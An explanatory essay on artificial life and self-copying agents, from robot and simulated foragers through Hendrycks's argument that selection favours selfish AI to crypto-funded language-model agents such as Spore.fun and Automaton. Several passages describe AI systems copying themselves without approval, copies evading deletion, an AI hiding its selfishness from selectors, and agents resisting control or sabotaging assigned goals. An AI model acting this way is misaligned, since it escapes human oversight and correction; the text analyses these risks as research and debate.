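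### The Cyber Rodents

The creatures in Tierra and Avida are programs, but in the Cyber Rodent project, Kenji Doya, Eiji Uchibe, Stefan Elfwing and their colleagues in Japan used robots to study survival and reproduction. Doya calls self-preservation and self-reproduction the "defining features of life" and treats them as constraints under which a robot has to learn. A robot had to capture battery packs from the floor to keep running, and it reproduced by exchanging "genes" with another robot by infrared. The genes were settings for the control program, so a robot's offspring was a new program in an existing body.

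Each robot was 22 centimetres long and had a camera, sensors and motorised wheels. MIT Technology Review's *I Rodent* describes some robots foraging and two circling each other in a mating dance, while another sat still. Doya called that one lazy because it didn't "expend energy to get a reward". Its behaviour shows how learning from rewards can fail to keep a robot alive. If moving uses energy and rarely leads to a reward, a robot may learn to sit still even as its battery runs down. Selection could correct this over generations, since robots whose settings make them idle leave few descendants.

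In later work on robot colonies, Elfwing and Doya reported that two mating strategies emerged. Some robots kept collecting energy when they saw a possible mate, while others went after the mate. Reproductive success depended on a robot's energy level, so foraging improved its later matings but left less time for mating.

Learning changed what a robot did during its life, while selection changed the settings that later robots started with.

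### A lineage can spread without wanting to

Small differences in growth rate add up quickly. Suppose two lineages start with equal numbers, one growing by 5% a generation and the other by 2%. After 100 generations, the faster lineage has multiplied by 1.05^100, or about 131.5, and the slower one by 1.02^100, or about 7.2. The faster lineage now makes up 131.5/(131.5 + 7.2), or about 95%, of the total.

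A rare variant takes longer to become common. If the faster lineage starts as one individual in 1,000 and the growth rates stay the same, it makes up less than 2% of the population after 100 generations, about 25% after 200, and 86% after 300.

The calculation works regardless of what the individuals are trying to do, if anything. A parasite in Tierra spread because it was short and its neighbours' code was available. It contained no representation of reproduction or of future descendants. Its ancestor did contain instructions for copying, but a photocopier has those too, and it isn't trying to reproduce. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* makes the same point about a moth whose wing pattern deceives predators. The genes behind the pattern have "interests" only in the sense that the pattern affects how many copies of them exist later.

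If the rules changed, foragers with a goal of copying themselves would behave differently from foragers that had only been selected for copying. Suppose foragers now had to touch a wall before they could copy themselves. A forager with copying as its goal would go to a wall as soon as it learned of the rule. Foragers produced by selection alone would follow their old habits, and their lineage would last only if some of them happened to bump into walls.

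Selection can even produce creatures that limit their own reproduction. Humans evolved by natural selection, yet as Boudry and Friederich note, birth rates have dropped sharply in country after country. (The theorist J. H. van Hateren proposes a case in between, an agent that carries a running estimate of its own fitness.)

### Rewarding gene copies directly

A designer can also make copying the thing that agents learn to achieve. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a reward for copies of their genes. At each step, agent i receives

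r = Σ k(i, j)

The sum runs over every living agent j, including i itself, and k is the fraction of genes that i and j share. A forager with two exact copies and one relative that shares half its genes gets a reward of 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5. When an agent dies, it receives a final reward equal to the discounted sum of k over its surviving relatives at all later steps.

This reverses the result for the homeostatic forager. A lone forager that reaches 80 and splits now gets 2 per step instead of 1, as long as both copies survive. The reward can also make death worthwhile. With a discount factor of 0.99, if an old forager can no longer copy itself and has 10 steps left, its own survival is worth about 9.6. If its food would let a younger copy produce another forager at once, and the newcomer lived for 40 steps, that would be worth about 33, so the old forager does better to give up its food and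 die.

In the experiment, five families of agents lived on a grid, where each agent used one unit of food per step and could attack its neighbours. An attacker that killed its victim took half the victim's food. The agents first learned to stay alive and to attack anyone they met. They then became good enough at foraging to reproduce. As the families grew, relatives met more often and attacked each other, and the average lifespan fell. Next, the agents learned to spare their relatives, and the average lifespan rose to its peak. Finally, old, infertile agents let younger relatives kill and eat them. The population grew, but the average lifespan fell again.

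Each agent could see how closely it was related to its neighbours, which made kin recognition fairly easy, but agents still had to learn what to do with this information. Genes in this world marked which family an agent belonged to. They didn't mutate or encode behaviour, so the changes in behaviour came from learning.

Abrantes and colleagues also compared their method with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that samples sets of network weights and shifts towards those that score best. When the best two families from each method shared a world, the CMA-ES families quickly died out. But the researchers acknowledge that CMA-ES was not designed for worlds where competitors keep changing, so this is weak evidence about evolutionary methods in general.

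These agents come closer than Tierra's creatures to having copying as a goal. Their networks learn to estimate future reward, which here amounts to how many copies of their genes will be alive. Still, a reward in training doesn't guarantee that the trained agent pursues what the reward measured. An agent may have learned only to spare relatives and attack strangers, and may go on doing so where this no longer helps its genes spread. The method needs someone outside the agents' world who knows the genes of every living agent, which the researchers say is possible only in simulation.

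Counting copies can also encourage reckless gambles. If a lineage triples each generation with probability 1/2 and otherwise dies out, its expected size grows by half each generation, but it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of lasting ten generations. Abrantes and colleagues suggest that future work could reward the logarithm of growth, log(r_t / r_(t−1)). Extinction would then count as an infinite loss, which no expected growth could outweigh.

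*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes separate rewards for a genotype's survival and its replication. The longevity reward is 1 for every step on which at least one copy of an agent's genotype is alive. The replication reward follows the change in the number of copies. If a lineage of identical foragers grows from two members to three, its longevity reward stays at 1, while its replication reward for that step is 1. Because every forager eventually dies, the longevity reward also encourages agents to copy themselves, but only enough to keep the lineage from dying out.

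### Would selection make AI selfish?

The argument about selection also applies to AI systems that nobody designed to reproduce. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that companies and armed forces will compete by adopting the most effective AI agents. He expects the most successful agents to tend to take over human roles, deceive others and gain power. He reasons that selection acts on any systems that vary and compete, and that selfish species usually have an advantage over altruistic ones.

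*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his argument, counts a trait as selfish if it expands AIs' influence at humans' expense. He does not use the word to mean spiteful or self-aware. An AI that automates a task and leaves many people jobless has behaved selfishly by this definition, even if it has no idea what a human is.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions of variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Many breeds have become meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. In the growth calculation, a breeder would decide which lineage grows by 5%. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts from a definition of natural selection broad enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection,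 where nobody chooses. So far, people have controlled which AI systems companies build, release and withdraw, and GPT-5 followed GPT-4 through those decisions rather than through competition in the wild.

They also point out that engineers borrow ideas across product lines and redesign systems in large jumps, whereas natural selection typically accumulates small changes within separate lines of descent. Commercial competition also doesn't always reward danger. Flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers and regulators cared about safety. Hendrycks himself acknowledges that this can happen.

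Breeding does not guarantee safety, though. Some breeders want fighting dogs, and an army might want lethal machines. Breeders can also get something they didn't want. Boudry and Friederich compare opaque AI systems to crops bred before anyone understood genetics, and mention that potato varieties sometimes turned poisonous. The comparison shows that people can breed things they don't understand, but it hardly shows that they can do so safely.

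An AI system might also realise that people are selecting against selfishness and hide its own. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. That is a fair objection to Hendrycks, but it can't rule out selfish AI in general. An agent could acquire self-preservation as a means to another goal, as Omohundro argued, and they set that possibility aside in their paper.

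Part of the disagreement is over what "selfish" means. Boudry and Friederich call an AI selfish if its own continued existence is one of its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. If customers kept choosing an AI that took more and more decisions away from people but had no interest in its own survival, Hendrycks would call it selfish, while Boudry and Friederich would call it domesticated. Their reply is a good answer to the claim that market competition will give machines a drive to survive, but a weaker one to the worry that people will select systems that leave them with less control.

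### From breeding to the wild

In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels revived the argument. They distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts the distinction and agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but disputes how close such evolution is.

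They worry that because anyone can copy and modify an AI model whose weights are public, many people with different aims now do the selecting. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, since thousands of farmers and dog owners produced the old crops and breeds without a central plan. He is right that having many breeders doesn't make selection blind, but it does make a bad line of models harder to stop.

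Another worry is that developers select AI for intelligence, which could make it harder to control, while breeders select animals for traits such as milk or fur, which don't affect people's ability to control them. Boudry points out that chess computers now far outplay humans without having become harder to control. But chess programs are a poor test for agents that can plan and understand who controls them, because, as he and Friederich observe, they have no understanding of their own situation.

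In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that breeders of complex AI will have to judge it by its behaviour, and that behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Those studies concern the ability to copy, and Müller and colleagues agree that the copying was not a product of evolution.

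The table compares four systems. One is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite the agent, and tests the result.

| System | What starts the copying | Where variation comes from | What decides which variants spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeding | The breeder | Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | The breeder's choices |
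| Darwin Gödel Machine | A procedure that its designers wrote | A language model's changes to the code | Mostly coding tests that people chose |
| Tierra | The creature itself | Random errors | Competition for memory and processor time |
| Most computer viruses | The virus itself | None | There are no variants to choose between |

A system moves from breeding towards the wild, or "goes feral", when it can start copies of itself without a person's approval. For blind selection, the copies must also inherit differences that affect how long they last or how often they copy themselves, and people must no longer decide which of them continue. A language-model agent might create such differences by editing its own instructions and passing them on. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, in announcing the work by Müller and colleagues, warns that AI could inherit acquired traits in this way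 and improve by design, without waiting for random mutations. Spore.fun, a live project in which language-model agents had to earn enough to keep running and could have offspring, is harder to place than any system in the table.

Attempts to remove feral systems can select for copies that are better at avoiding removal. Suppose a million copies are running and 1,000 of them carry a change that helps them avoid deletion. A clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones. That leaves 9,990 ordinary copies and 500 evasive ones, which raises the evasive share from 0.1% to almost 5%. A second clean-up with the same removal rates leaves about 100 ordinary copies and 250 evasive ones, or 71% evasive.

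Boudry accepts this risk and thinks that some AI systems will probably go feral eventually. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. That is plausible if defenders can adapt as fast as the AI systems, but decades of experience with computer viruses doesn't show whether they will be able to, because those viruses mostly don't evolve.

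If humans lost control of how AI systems are copied, blind selection would not necessarily follow. Boudry and Friederich suggest that sufficiently intelligent systems might plan their own successors, much as engineers do now. Such a population could be dangerous even if it did not evolve by Darwinian selection.

In practice, regulators will find it hard to decide when a system has moved from breeding to an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that this distinction will be hard to use until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. They call for assessing the whole system around a model, because a model that can't copy itself may still run inside software that can.

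## An agent that estimates its own fitness

Tierra's parasites had no goal of reproducing, and the agents of Abrantes and colleagues needed someone outside their world to count the copies of their genes. J. H. van Hateren, who worked mainly on vision before turning to theories of life and mind, describes an agent that makes its own rough estimate of its fitness from moment to moment. This estimate determines how much the agent changes its behaviour. He argues that all agency began with this mechanism, that even bacteria have it, and that there are compelling reasons not to build it into machines.

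### The two loops

The first loop is ordinary selection, in which an agent's true fitness governs how fast it copies itself. True fitness goes up and down during the agent's life, dropping when food runs short and reaching zero at death. The agent cannot observe it directly, because calculating it would take a detailed simulation of the agent, its surroundings and its competitors.

The second loop runs through the agent itself. The agent combines signs it can detect, such as its stored energy and the food nearby, into an estimate of its fitness. The lower the estimate, the larger the random changes the agent makes to its behaviour. The new behaviour alters the agent's true fitness, which alters the signs, and the loop starts again. In *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized in Artificial Agents*, van Hateren (2015) makes the variance of the changes (their average squared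 size) roughly inversely proportional to the estimate.

The forager could estimate its fitness by counting its meals over the last 80 steps and dividing by 4. Four meals replace the energy it uses in that time, so an estimate of 1 means it is breaking even. Eight meals give an estimate of 2, and one meal gives 0.25. Suppose the forager walks a certain number of squares in a straight line before it turns, and occasionally changes this number by a random amount. If its estimate falls from 2 to 0.25, the variance of these changes rises eightfold. Their typical size is the square root of the variance, so it rises by a factor of √8, for example from 1 square to about 2.8.

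The estimate does not affect the direction of a change. The forager can infer from its meal count that its present habit is failing, but not whether a longer or shorter walk would be better. If it already knows what would help, from an inherited habit or earlier learning, it can do that. Van Hateren reserves the second loop for changes whose effects the agent cannot foresee.

The same loop can work across generations, with mutations in place of changes in behaviour. Cells mutate faster when they lack nutrients or are exposed to toxins. In *Active causation and the origin of meaning*, van Hateren (2013) cites the molecular processes behind this as the only direct empirical support for his model.

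### Why it pays to gamble when things go badly

Suppose the patches of food move further apart, and a forager must lengthen its walk by at least 5 squares to eat well. If its changes follow a normal distribution with a typical size of 1 square, a single change has about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of being enough. With a typical size of 2.8 squares, the chance is about 4%. A change that shortens the walk by at least 5 squares is just as likely, but it does little further harm to a forager that is already about to starve.

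In a lineage of 100 such foragers, about four would find the new habit. If the other 96 stopped and the four doubled in number every 40 steps, as foragers do when food is plentiful, the lineage would have 128 members after 200 steps. Their fitness estimates would have risen by then, so they would make only small changes and mostly keep the habit. A lineage that always made large changes would soon lose the habit, and one that always made small changes would probably have died out before finding it.

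The gamble pays only because the few successes multiply. For each individual forager, the likeliest result is still that it starves.

### What the simulations showed

Van Hateren tested the idea in a very simple world. One number describes an agent's inherited type, and another describes the environment, which drifts at random, sometimes quickly and sometimes slowly. An agent's fitness is higher the closer the two numbers are, and crowding lowers the fitness of all agents. In an otherwise empty world, a perfectly matched agent can expect 3 offspring in its lifetime, an agent 5 units off about 1.8, and one 10 units off about 0.4.

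Two populations competed in each simulation. In one, the typical size of a mutation was fixed, and in the other it was 3.6/(estimate + 0.1). This rule is steeper than the one in the forager example because the typical size, rather than the variance, varies inversely with the estimate. When the estimate falls from 2 to 0.25, the typical mutation becomes six times as large and the variance rises 36-fold. Van Hateren chose the formula because it worked well, and he expected that others would work better.

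He ran 100 such competitions, giving the fixed population a typical mutation size between 0.5 and 3.5. The population that used the estimate did better every time, and over 600 lifetimes it drove its rivals towards extinction. The range included 2, which was close to the best fixed value, so this population did not win just because its rivals' mutation sizes were badly chosen. In a second set of 100 competitions, agents could also change their behaviour within a lifetime, and those that used an estimate to guide these changes again won every time. He got the same result for agents that tried out possible behaviours in an internal simulation before acting.

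These results show that steered randomness beats unsteered randomness, at least in this world, but not that it beats working out what to do. The agents' estimates exactly equalled their true fitness. Van Hateren justified this by supposing that an agent could sense both its own type and the state of the environment. But an agent that can sense both also knows which way to change. It can't direct its mutations, but it could adjust its behaviour to fit the environment without making random changes. The forager's meal count is a fairer test, because it doesn't indicate which way to change.

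Exact estimates are also unrealistic. Van Hateren got similar results when he added small errors, such as shifting the measured gap between agent and environment by 1 unit, but a real agent's estimate could be much less accurate. The model also treats the number of agents of each type as a continuous quantity, so a lineage can shrink to a tiny fraction of an agent and then recover. In a real lineage of five foragers, each with a 4% chance of finding the new habit, the chance that any of them finds it is less than one in five.

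Van Hateren also analysed the path that a lineage takes through the possible types. For each simulated lineage, he compared how probable its mutations were under the steered rule with how probable they were under a fixed one. By his formula, if the steered rule gives half the variance of the fixed rule, each mutation favours the steered rule by a factor of only about 1.1 on average, but these factors multiply, so 50 mutations favour it by a factor of about 125. He concludes that the estimate gradually comes to determine the path almost completely.

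That conclusion is too strong. The ratio measures how sure an observer can be about which rule produced the path. After enough tosses, an observer can be almost certain that a coin lands heads 51% of the time, but the order of heads and tails is still nearly all chance.

### The agent's goal and its freedom

Van Hateren makes three claims about an agent with the second loop. The first is that the agent's ultimate goal is a high estimate of its own fitness. Van Hateren (2015) gives a statistical reason in *The Natural Emergence of (Bio)Semiosic Phenomena*. An agent moves quickly away from behaviour that comes with large changes and stays longer where changes are small. For example, a forager might have only two habits, with a 10% chance of dropping the good one at each opportunity and an 80% chance of dropping the bad one. It would spend eight-ninths of its time on the good habit, even though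 its switches are undirected.

But sand on a vibrating metal plate does something similar. Grains bounce around where the plate shakes and collect along the lines where it is still, and nobody thinks the sand wants to get there. Van Hateren accepts that this kind of randomness can occur in non-living nature, where he expects it to be short-lived. In an organism, the estimate that controls the randomness is internal, and evolution preserves it because it raises fitness. This distinguishes organisms from the sand, but it also means that his case for calling something a goal depends on where the estimate is and how it came about, not on the statistics alone.

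More specific goals, such as finding food and avoiding danger, are parts of the ultimate goal. They always serve the estimate but can fail to serve true fitness. If the forager's sensor registered pebbles as food, a forager surrounded by them would have a high estimate and make only small changes to its behaviour until it starved.

His second claim is that the estimate is about true fitness, which is outside the estimate, in roughly the way that the word "tree" is about trees. He thinks this requires more than a physical connection. An agent could estimate its fitness in many different ways, but it has to do so reasonably well, because selection removes lineages whose estimates no longer track true fitness. The parts of the estimate are then about parts of the world, as a bacterium's response to glucose is about glucose. The account allows for mistakes, as any theory of meaning must, so the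 pebble-eater's count can be about food and still be wrong.

The third claim is that the agent has what Van Hateren calls "some behavioural freedom". Random changes make its behaviour unpredictable, but the behaviour is not merely random, because the agent's goal controls the size of the changes. Van Hateren considers "choice of action" too strong a phrase for most species, and he thinks human free will also involves consciousness and reasoning.

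These claims go far beyond the simulations, in which the estimate was a single number in a program. In organisms, van Hateren expects it to be spread through the whole body, with no single variable representing it. Experimenters would find such an estimate hard to locate and therefore hard to rule out. *Consciousness Results when Communication Modifies the Form of Self-Estimated Fitness* (van Hateren, 2014) describes the theory mainly as a conceptual aid and less as a first step towards a comprehensive quantitative model.

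### Whether steered randomness is control

Van Hateren thinks that a fully deterministic system cannot have agency, however complicated it is, because it only passes on causes that began elsewhere, as cogwheels in a clock do. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) argue instead, from the concept of control, that determinism would not undermine agency, and that the degree of agency depends on how many layers of structure inside the agent direct its behaviour.

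A forager that turns towards food whenever it sees some has more control, in the everyday sense, over whether it eats than one that randomly alters its walk when it is hungry. But only the second forager shows what van Hateren calls agency in the narrow sense. He allows that a reliable habit may have come from past agency, when the agent or its ancestors were still searching for it, but following the habit once it is automatic does not directly involve agency. Oddly, this means that a forager loses agency as it learns more about its world, since it has fewer occasions to change its behaviour at random.

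He could reply that his theory concerns control over a whole course of behaviour, and that agency builds up over many turns of the loop and does not exist in an instant. The forager with two habits does have a kind of long-run control, since it spends most of its time on the good habit. But people who have to judge a machine often want to know about a single act, such as whether it meant to disable a switch. If that act was one random change among thousands, the theory gives little reason to attribute it to the agent.

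A different objection comes from biosemiotics, the study of signs and meaning in living things. Some of its leading researchers hold that a controller must be separate from what it controls. Van Hateren replies that this requirement assumes a deterministic system. In his loop, the estimate affects the randomness and the randomness affects the next estimate, until nobody can separate the two. An observer who only watches the behaviour may indeed be unable to separate them, but in a program an experimenter can fix the estimate at 1, run the forager again and see what changes.

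He also concludes that agency is strongly emergent, meaning that it is real and that a description of the loop's parts cannot replace it. C. J. Rodríguez Higuera's *Just how emergent is the emergence of semiosis?* took up the question (semiosis is the making of meaning). *Publications by Hans van Hateren* lists his 2017 letter in response, "A clear and understood case of strong emergence". He argues in part that mathematics can describe random processes only indirectly, through probabilities. That limits what anyone can predict about the forager, but it doesn't show that there is more to the forager than its counter, its random changes and its world.

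### Whether a pseudo-random generator would do

Most programs get their random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, a fixed formula that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence with no obvious pattern. The same seed always gives the same sequence. If the forager used such a generator, someone who knew the seed and the state of the world could predict every step.

This makes no difference to the benefit for a lineage. In his own competitions, van Hateren calculated what share of each type would mutate into every other type instead of drawing mutations at random, and the steered population still won. The statistical argument for the goal also works with a pseudo-random generator, provided that its numbers are unrelated to where the food is.

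Freedom is harder to establish. Van Hateren states that his models don't depend on where the randomness comes from, but he concedes that if it is only apparent, the freedom might be only apparent too. He thinks randomness in the real world is probably not just apparent, for three reasons. Quantum physics appears to include genuine randomness. Current physical theories are incomplete and may not hold beyond the range where people have tested them. And tiny uncertainties grow so quickly that even in a classical universe, not knowing the position of a single electron would soon make exact prediction impossible.

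None of this gives a forager with a known random seed the kind of freedom that van Hateren describes, because its behaviour is exactly repeatable whether or not electrons behave randomly. A designer who wanted that freedom would presumably have to connect the program to a physical source of noise, such as thermal noise in a circuit.

Imagine two copies of the forager in identical worlds. One gets its numbers from a noisy circuit, and the other gets a recording of the same numbers. They have the same estimates, make the same changes and eat the same meals. It would be strange if only the first were free, since they differ only in where their numbers come from. Some philosophers would accept that conclusion because they think freedom requires a future that is still open. But anyone who ties freedom to acting for one's own reasons has no ground for treating the two foragers differently.

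### Whose estimate it is

Selection shaped how an organism estimates its fitness, and a designer decided that the forager would count its meals and divide by 4. So it isn't obvious why a high estimate should be the agent's goal and not selection's or the designer's.

Van Hateren answers that an organism produces and uses its estimate of fitness, whereas high true fitness is only a consequence of outside selection against low fitness, and so is not a goal of the organism. The form of the estimate is not fixed, since many ways of estimating fitness work about equally well, and an organism can change its own method through learning.

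The pebble-eater supports part of this answer. Its behaviour follows its estimate, which is high even though its fitness is collapsing. So the estimate explains what the individual does, even when selection would favour something else. The estimate is the agent's own in the sense that it is the part of the agent that causes the behaviour. A thermostat's setting is its own in the same sense, but few people would say that the thermostat cares about the temperature.

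That leaves the freedom in how the estimate works. If selection permits several ways of estimating fitness, an accident of ancestry may decide which one an organism inherits, and the organism is no more responsible for that accident than for selection. Learning gives a better reason to call the estimate the organism's own. Suppose one forager learns from its own shortages that water matters, while its sibling, born in a wet place, never does. Their estimates now differ because of what happened to each and how each responded. Selection or a designer still supplied the method of learning, but people didn't choose their genes or upbringing either, and they would have no goals of their own if an outside origin were enough to disqualify a goal.

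Van Hateren argues that an organism's estimate is about fitness because selection has removed its competitors. A newly designed forager has no such history, and its count is about food because its designer meant it to be. By van Hateren's reasoning, that could change if its descendants competed for many generations and their estimates could also evolve.

### Three unsolved engineering problems

Van Hateren thinks that the later parts of his theory, such as getting agents to agree on the meaning of symbols, need nothing beyond existing robotics. The foundation is much harder, and he names three problems:

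1. The agents would have to reproduce entirely by themselves, which includes gathering the materials and energy.
2. Their initial structure would have to allow evolution to continue indefinitely without running out of new possibilities.
3. They would need a first version of the estimate that follows true fitness reasonably well, controls the size of random changes, and can itself evolve and learn.

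In a simulated world, the first problem almost disappears because the designer can make copying as easy as they like. The second problem remains, as Tierra's slowdown showed.

The third is easy for the forager because few things affect its fitness. In a richer world, an agent could change many behaviours, and changing them all would be wasteful. If it is short of water, it should vary how it looks for water and leave its other habits alone. So the estimate has to include how each sign and behaviour relates to fitness. Van Hateren thinks such an estimate would be very hard to design from first principles, but that evolution could readily produce it.

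### His case against building it

Solving these problems would create a worse one, because the agents could multiply like a plague while pursuing goals unrelated to human ones. Van Hateren also expects occasional waves of extinction, wasted resources and competition with living things, including people.

The obvious remedy is to replace the fitness estimate with a measure of something useful. Suppose the foragers estimate how well they are moving stones, and make large random changes to their habits when they move few. The good stone-movers then have to be copied, or their habits will be lost when they stop functioning. People can do the copying, as breeders do. If the foragers copy themselves, which of them multiply depends on how much food they get, not on how many stones they move.

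The substitute goal may then drift. If the measure can mutate, some foragers will be born with one that counts meals a little as well as stones. They will change their habits when they are eating badly, so they will tend to find more food and leave more copies. Descendants that give meals even more weight will do better still, until the stones hardly count. Van Hateren thinks any such goal will turn into an estimate of fitness "gradually, but inevitably" unless someone can isolate it from change. He expects this to happen faster in intelligent agents, because intelligence requires an agent to keep changing its smaller goals and finding new ones.

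Isolating the estimate may be more practical in software than he suggests. He points out that an organism's estimate is presumably spread throughout its body, which makes it impossible to protect. A programmer can keep the stone measure in one place and check every copy against the original. This would stop the measure from mutating, but selection could still favour foragers whose other habits made them eat well however few stones they moved. The measure could then survive unchanged while having less and less influence on what the foragers did.

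People can avoid the drift for as long as they control the copying. Van Hateren compares this to animal husbandry and accepts that it can work. He thinks such control would presumably be unethical for agents intelligent enough to reason with symbols, and that these agents would resist it and might sabotage the goals people gave them.

On his theory, even successful isolation would leave the machine's symbols dependent on people for their meaning. An estimate of stone-moving has no close link to fitness, so it would not be about anything in the way that an organism's estimate is. He leaves open whether someone could find another mechanism that gives a machine meanings of its own without giving it the goal of reproducing.

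## Language-model agents that must earn their running costs

Van Hateren listed gathering materials and energy among the unsolved problems of building a machine that reproduces entirely by itself. Since late 2024, several developers have tried to avoid this problem. A program that can rent computing power needs only money, so they give a language-model agent a balance, deduct its running costs, and leave it to earn more before the balance reaches zero. Unlike the food in the forager's world, which appears on its own, this money has to come from somebody, so how far an agent supports itself depends largely on who pays and why.

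### Spore.fun

Terminal of Truths, an art project by the AI researcher Andy Ayrey, had already shown that a language model could attract money. It posted on the social network X and persuaded the investor Marc Andreessen to give it $50,000 in Bitcoin. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out computing power, went further with Spore.fun, a "Hunger Games for AI agents" launched on 25 December 2024. Hu and Rong (2025) studied the project in *Spore in the Wild*, collecting the original agent's posts, tracing payments and interviewing the developers twice.

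Each agent issued its own meme coin, a cryptocurrency whose price rests mostly on jokes and attention, and paid for its computing with the proceeds. If the coin reached a valuation of $500,000, the agent could reproduce. If it did not reach that figure within a set time, such as 14 days, the agent shut itself down and its remaining money went into a common fund. Each parent was designed to pass on its settings, such as how often it posted, with random changes.

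The valuation is the latest price of one coin multiplied by the number of coins, so it can be far larger than the agent's cash. If a billion coins exist and the most recent sale was at $0.0005 per coin, the valuation is $500,000 even if the agent holds only a few thousand dollars. The rule therefore favoured agents if traders expected their coins to rise in price, whether or not the agents did anything useful.

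The original agent had two offspring, Adam and Eve. They had six offspring between them, those six had four, and those four had one. The six averaged only two-thirds of an offspring each, too few to sustain a population. By 18 May 2025 all 13 descendants were gone and only the original agent was still running, with a coin valued at $1.1 million and $114,072 in its wallet.

Traders known as snipers did much of the early damage. They watched the accounts that funded new launches and bought up a newborn agent's coin the moment it went on sale, which left little for ordinary buyers and drained the money the newborn needed. The developers wrote a patch that spread each launch over seven candidate coins. Legitimate users complained, and the developers replaced it with a more elaborate procedure. Hu and Rong describe these changes as an evolutionary response, but no agent evolved them. People wrote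 them. The researchers themselves ask whether agents that need such protection are evolving in the wild or in "a heavily curated, albeit dangerous, digital terrarium". (They also report both that snipers wiped out Generation 1 and that the original agent survived. Perhaps they count the failed launches as a generation.)

Spore.fun falls somewhere between dog breeding and Tierra. The developers wrote the copying procedure, as with the Darwin Gödel Machine, but the traders who decided which agents reproduced wanted a profit and had no plan for the lineage. Selection probably didn't achieve much in five generations. Hu and Rong found that bursts of public enthusiasm could matter more to an agent's early prospects than anything in its code, and offspring don't inherit their parent's luck. They also describe Adam and Eve as having identical code, in which case selection had no inherited difference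 between those two to act on.

Adam and Eve came to differ in what they posted. After they had run separately for about two weeks, a developer proposed giving their offspring "community DNA", meaning features suggested by people. Adam posted that it wanted "no human-interaction features" in its descendants, while Eve posted that it welcomed the idea.

Hu and Rong call this "emergent self-determination", but they see no conscious decision or intrinsic intent behind the split. Both agents used the same language model, which picks its words partly at random. Each agent's output also depended on a stored memory of its exchanges on X, and those memories held different conversations. Hu and Rong note that nobody could reliably reproduce the path that led to the split.

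Two agents are too few to tell how much of the difference came from memory and how much from chance. Adam might have welcomed the proposal too if someone had restored its memory and asked again. Another episode gives some support to the memory explanation: trolls found that an agent would start repeating an insult if they repeated it often enough. Adam's policy may similarly have echoed what people had been posting to it.

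A person, Tong, then had to turn the two posts into rules. Under Tong's memo, Adam's descendants would enter a "fast, brutal, merciless" contest without protection from snipers. Eve's descendants would accept proposals from people and divide their funds in fixed proportions.

The agents ran on hardware designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering a program. This protected them from one kind of interference, but they still depended on people for almost everything else. Traders supplied the money, and developers rescued the agents and kept a kill switch that could end any of them. X could suspend accounts that it judged inauthentic. Even the original agent's posting was mostly a response to other people, since 16,268 of the 17,214 posts that Hu and Rong collected from it were replies. Hu and Rong think the agents tried to survive because they were programmed to, not because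 of anything like fear.

### Automaton

On 17 February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen announced on X that he had made the first AI that pays its own running costs, improves itself and "replicates without a human", and he called it the birth of superintelligent life.

Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas*, an article on a Portuguese technology site, describes the rules of Wen's system, Automaton. The system starts with a cryptocurrency wallet that has to cover all its costs, and it can launch websites and sell products or services. It stops when the wallet is empty. If it makes enough profit, it can create a copy of itself and put money in the copy's wallet. These rules are nearly the same as the forager's, except that the system runs on money instead of energy.

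Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, replied two days later, "Bro, this is wrong." ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* reports that he objected to lengthening the "feedback distance" between humans and AIs. The longer a system runs before people can correct it, the further it can drift from anything they want. He argued that lengthening this distance produces "slop" today, but raises the risk of an irreversible bad outcome for humanity once AI is powerful enough to be dangerous. He thought developers should choose the direction of AI rather than try to speed it up further.

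Pplware describes Buterin as worried about giving AI something like a survival instinct. In the posts that ForkLog quotes, he makes a different point, which would apply equally to an agent that had no interest in surviving but ran for years without human correction.

Having to earn money gives an agent feedback from its customers, but not from everyone else it affects. A supporter of Automaton could argue that this feedback is useful because customers won't pay for useless work. Kaixin Tang, who launched a similar project called iLands that summer, argued in PawLogic's *iLands launches* (2026) that an economy shows "whether anyone paid, returned, or built on the result". But an agent that sends 10,000 unwanted emails and finds one buyer gets feedback only from that buyer. The other 9,999 people each lose a little time and can't charge the agent for it.

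EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* raises a more practical doubt about independence. An agent with its own wallet still usually relies on a language model that a company trains and hosts. That company could presumably cut off the agent's access, however much money the agent had.

None of these three reports gives independent evidence that an Automaton has covered its own costs or paid for a copy. Pplware describes what the system can do according to its maker, and ForkLog and EtherWorld cover the argument with Buterin. The rule that allows an Automaton to copy itself doesn't show that any has done so. Even if Wen's claims are true, somebody had to fund the first wallet, and people have to buy what the agent sells.

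### The iLands token budget

Tang's company, PawLogic, launched iLands in July 2026. Users create an agent through an app, without programming, by choosing its name, purpose and personality. According to Inc. Russia's summary of a report in Nature, the agents run on language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and others. They keep memories, sell services, and hire one another. Everything they do uses up tokens, which are iLands' internal currency, not the pieces of text that language models process.

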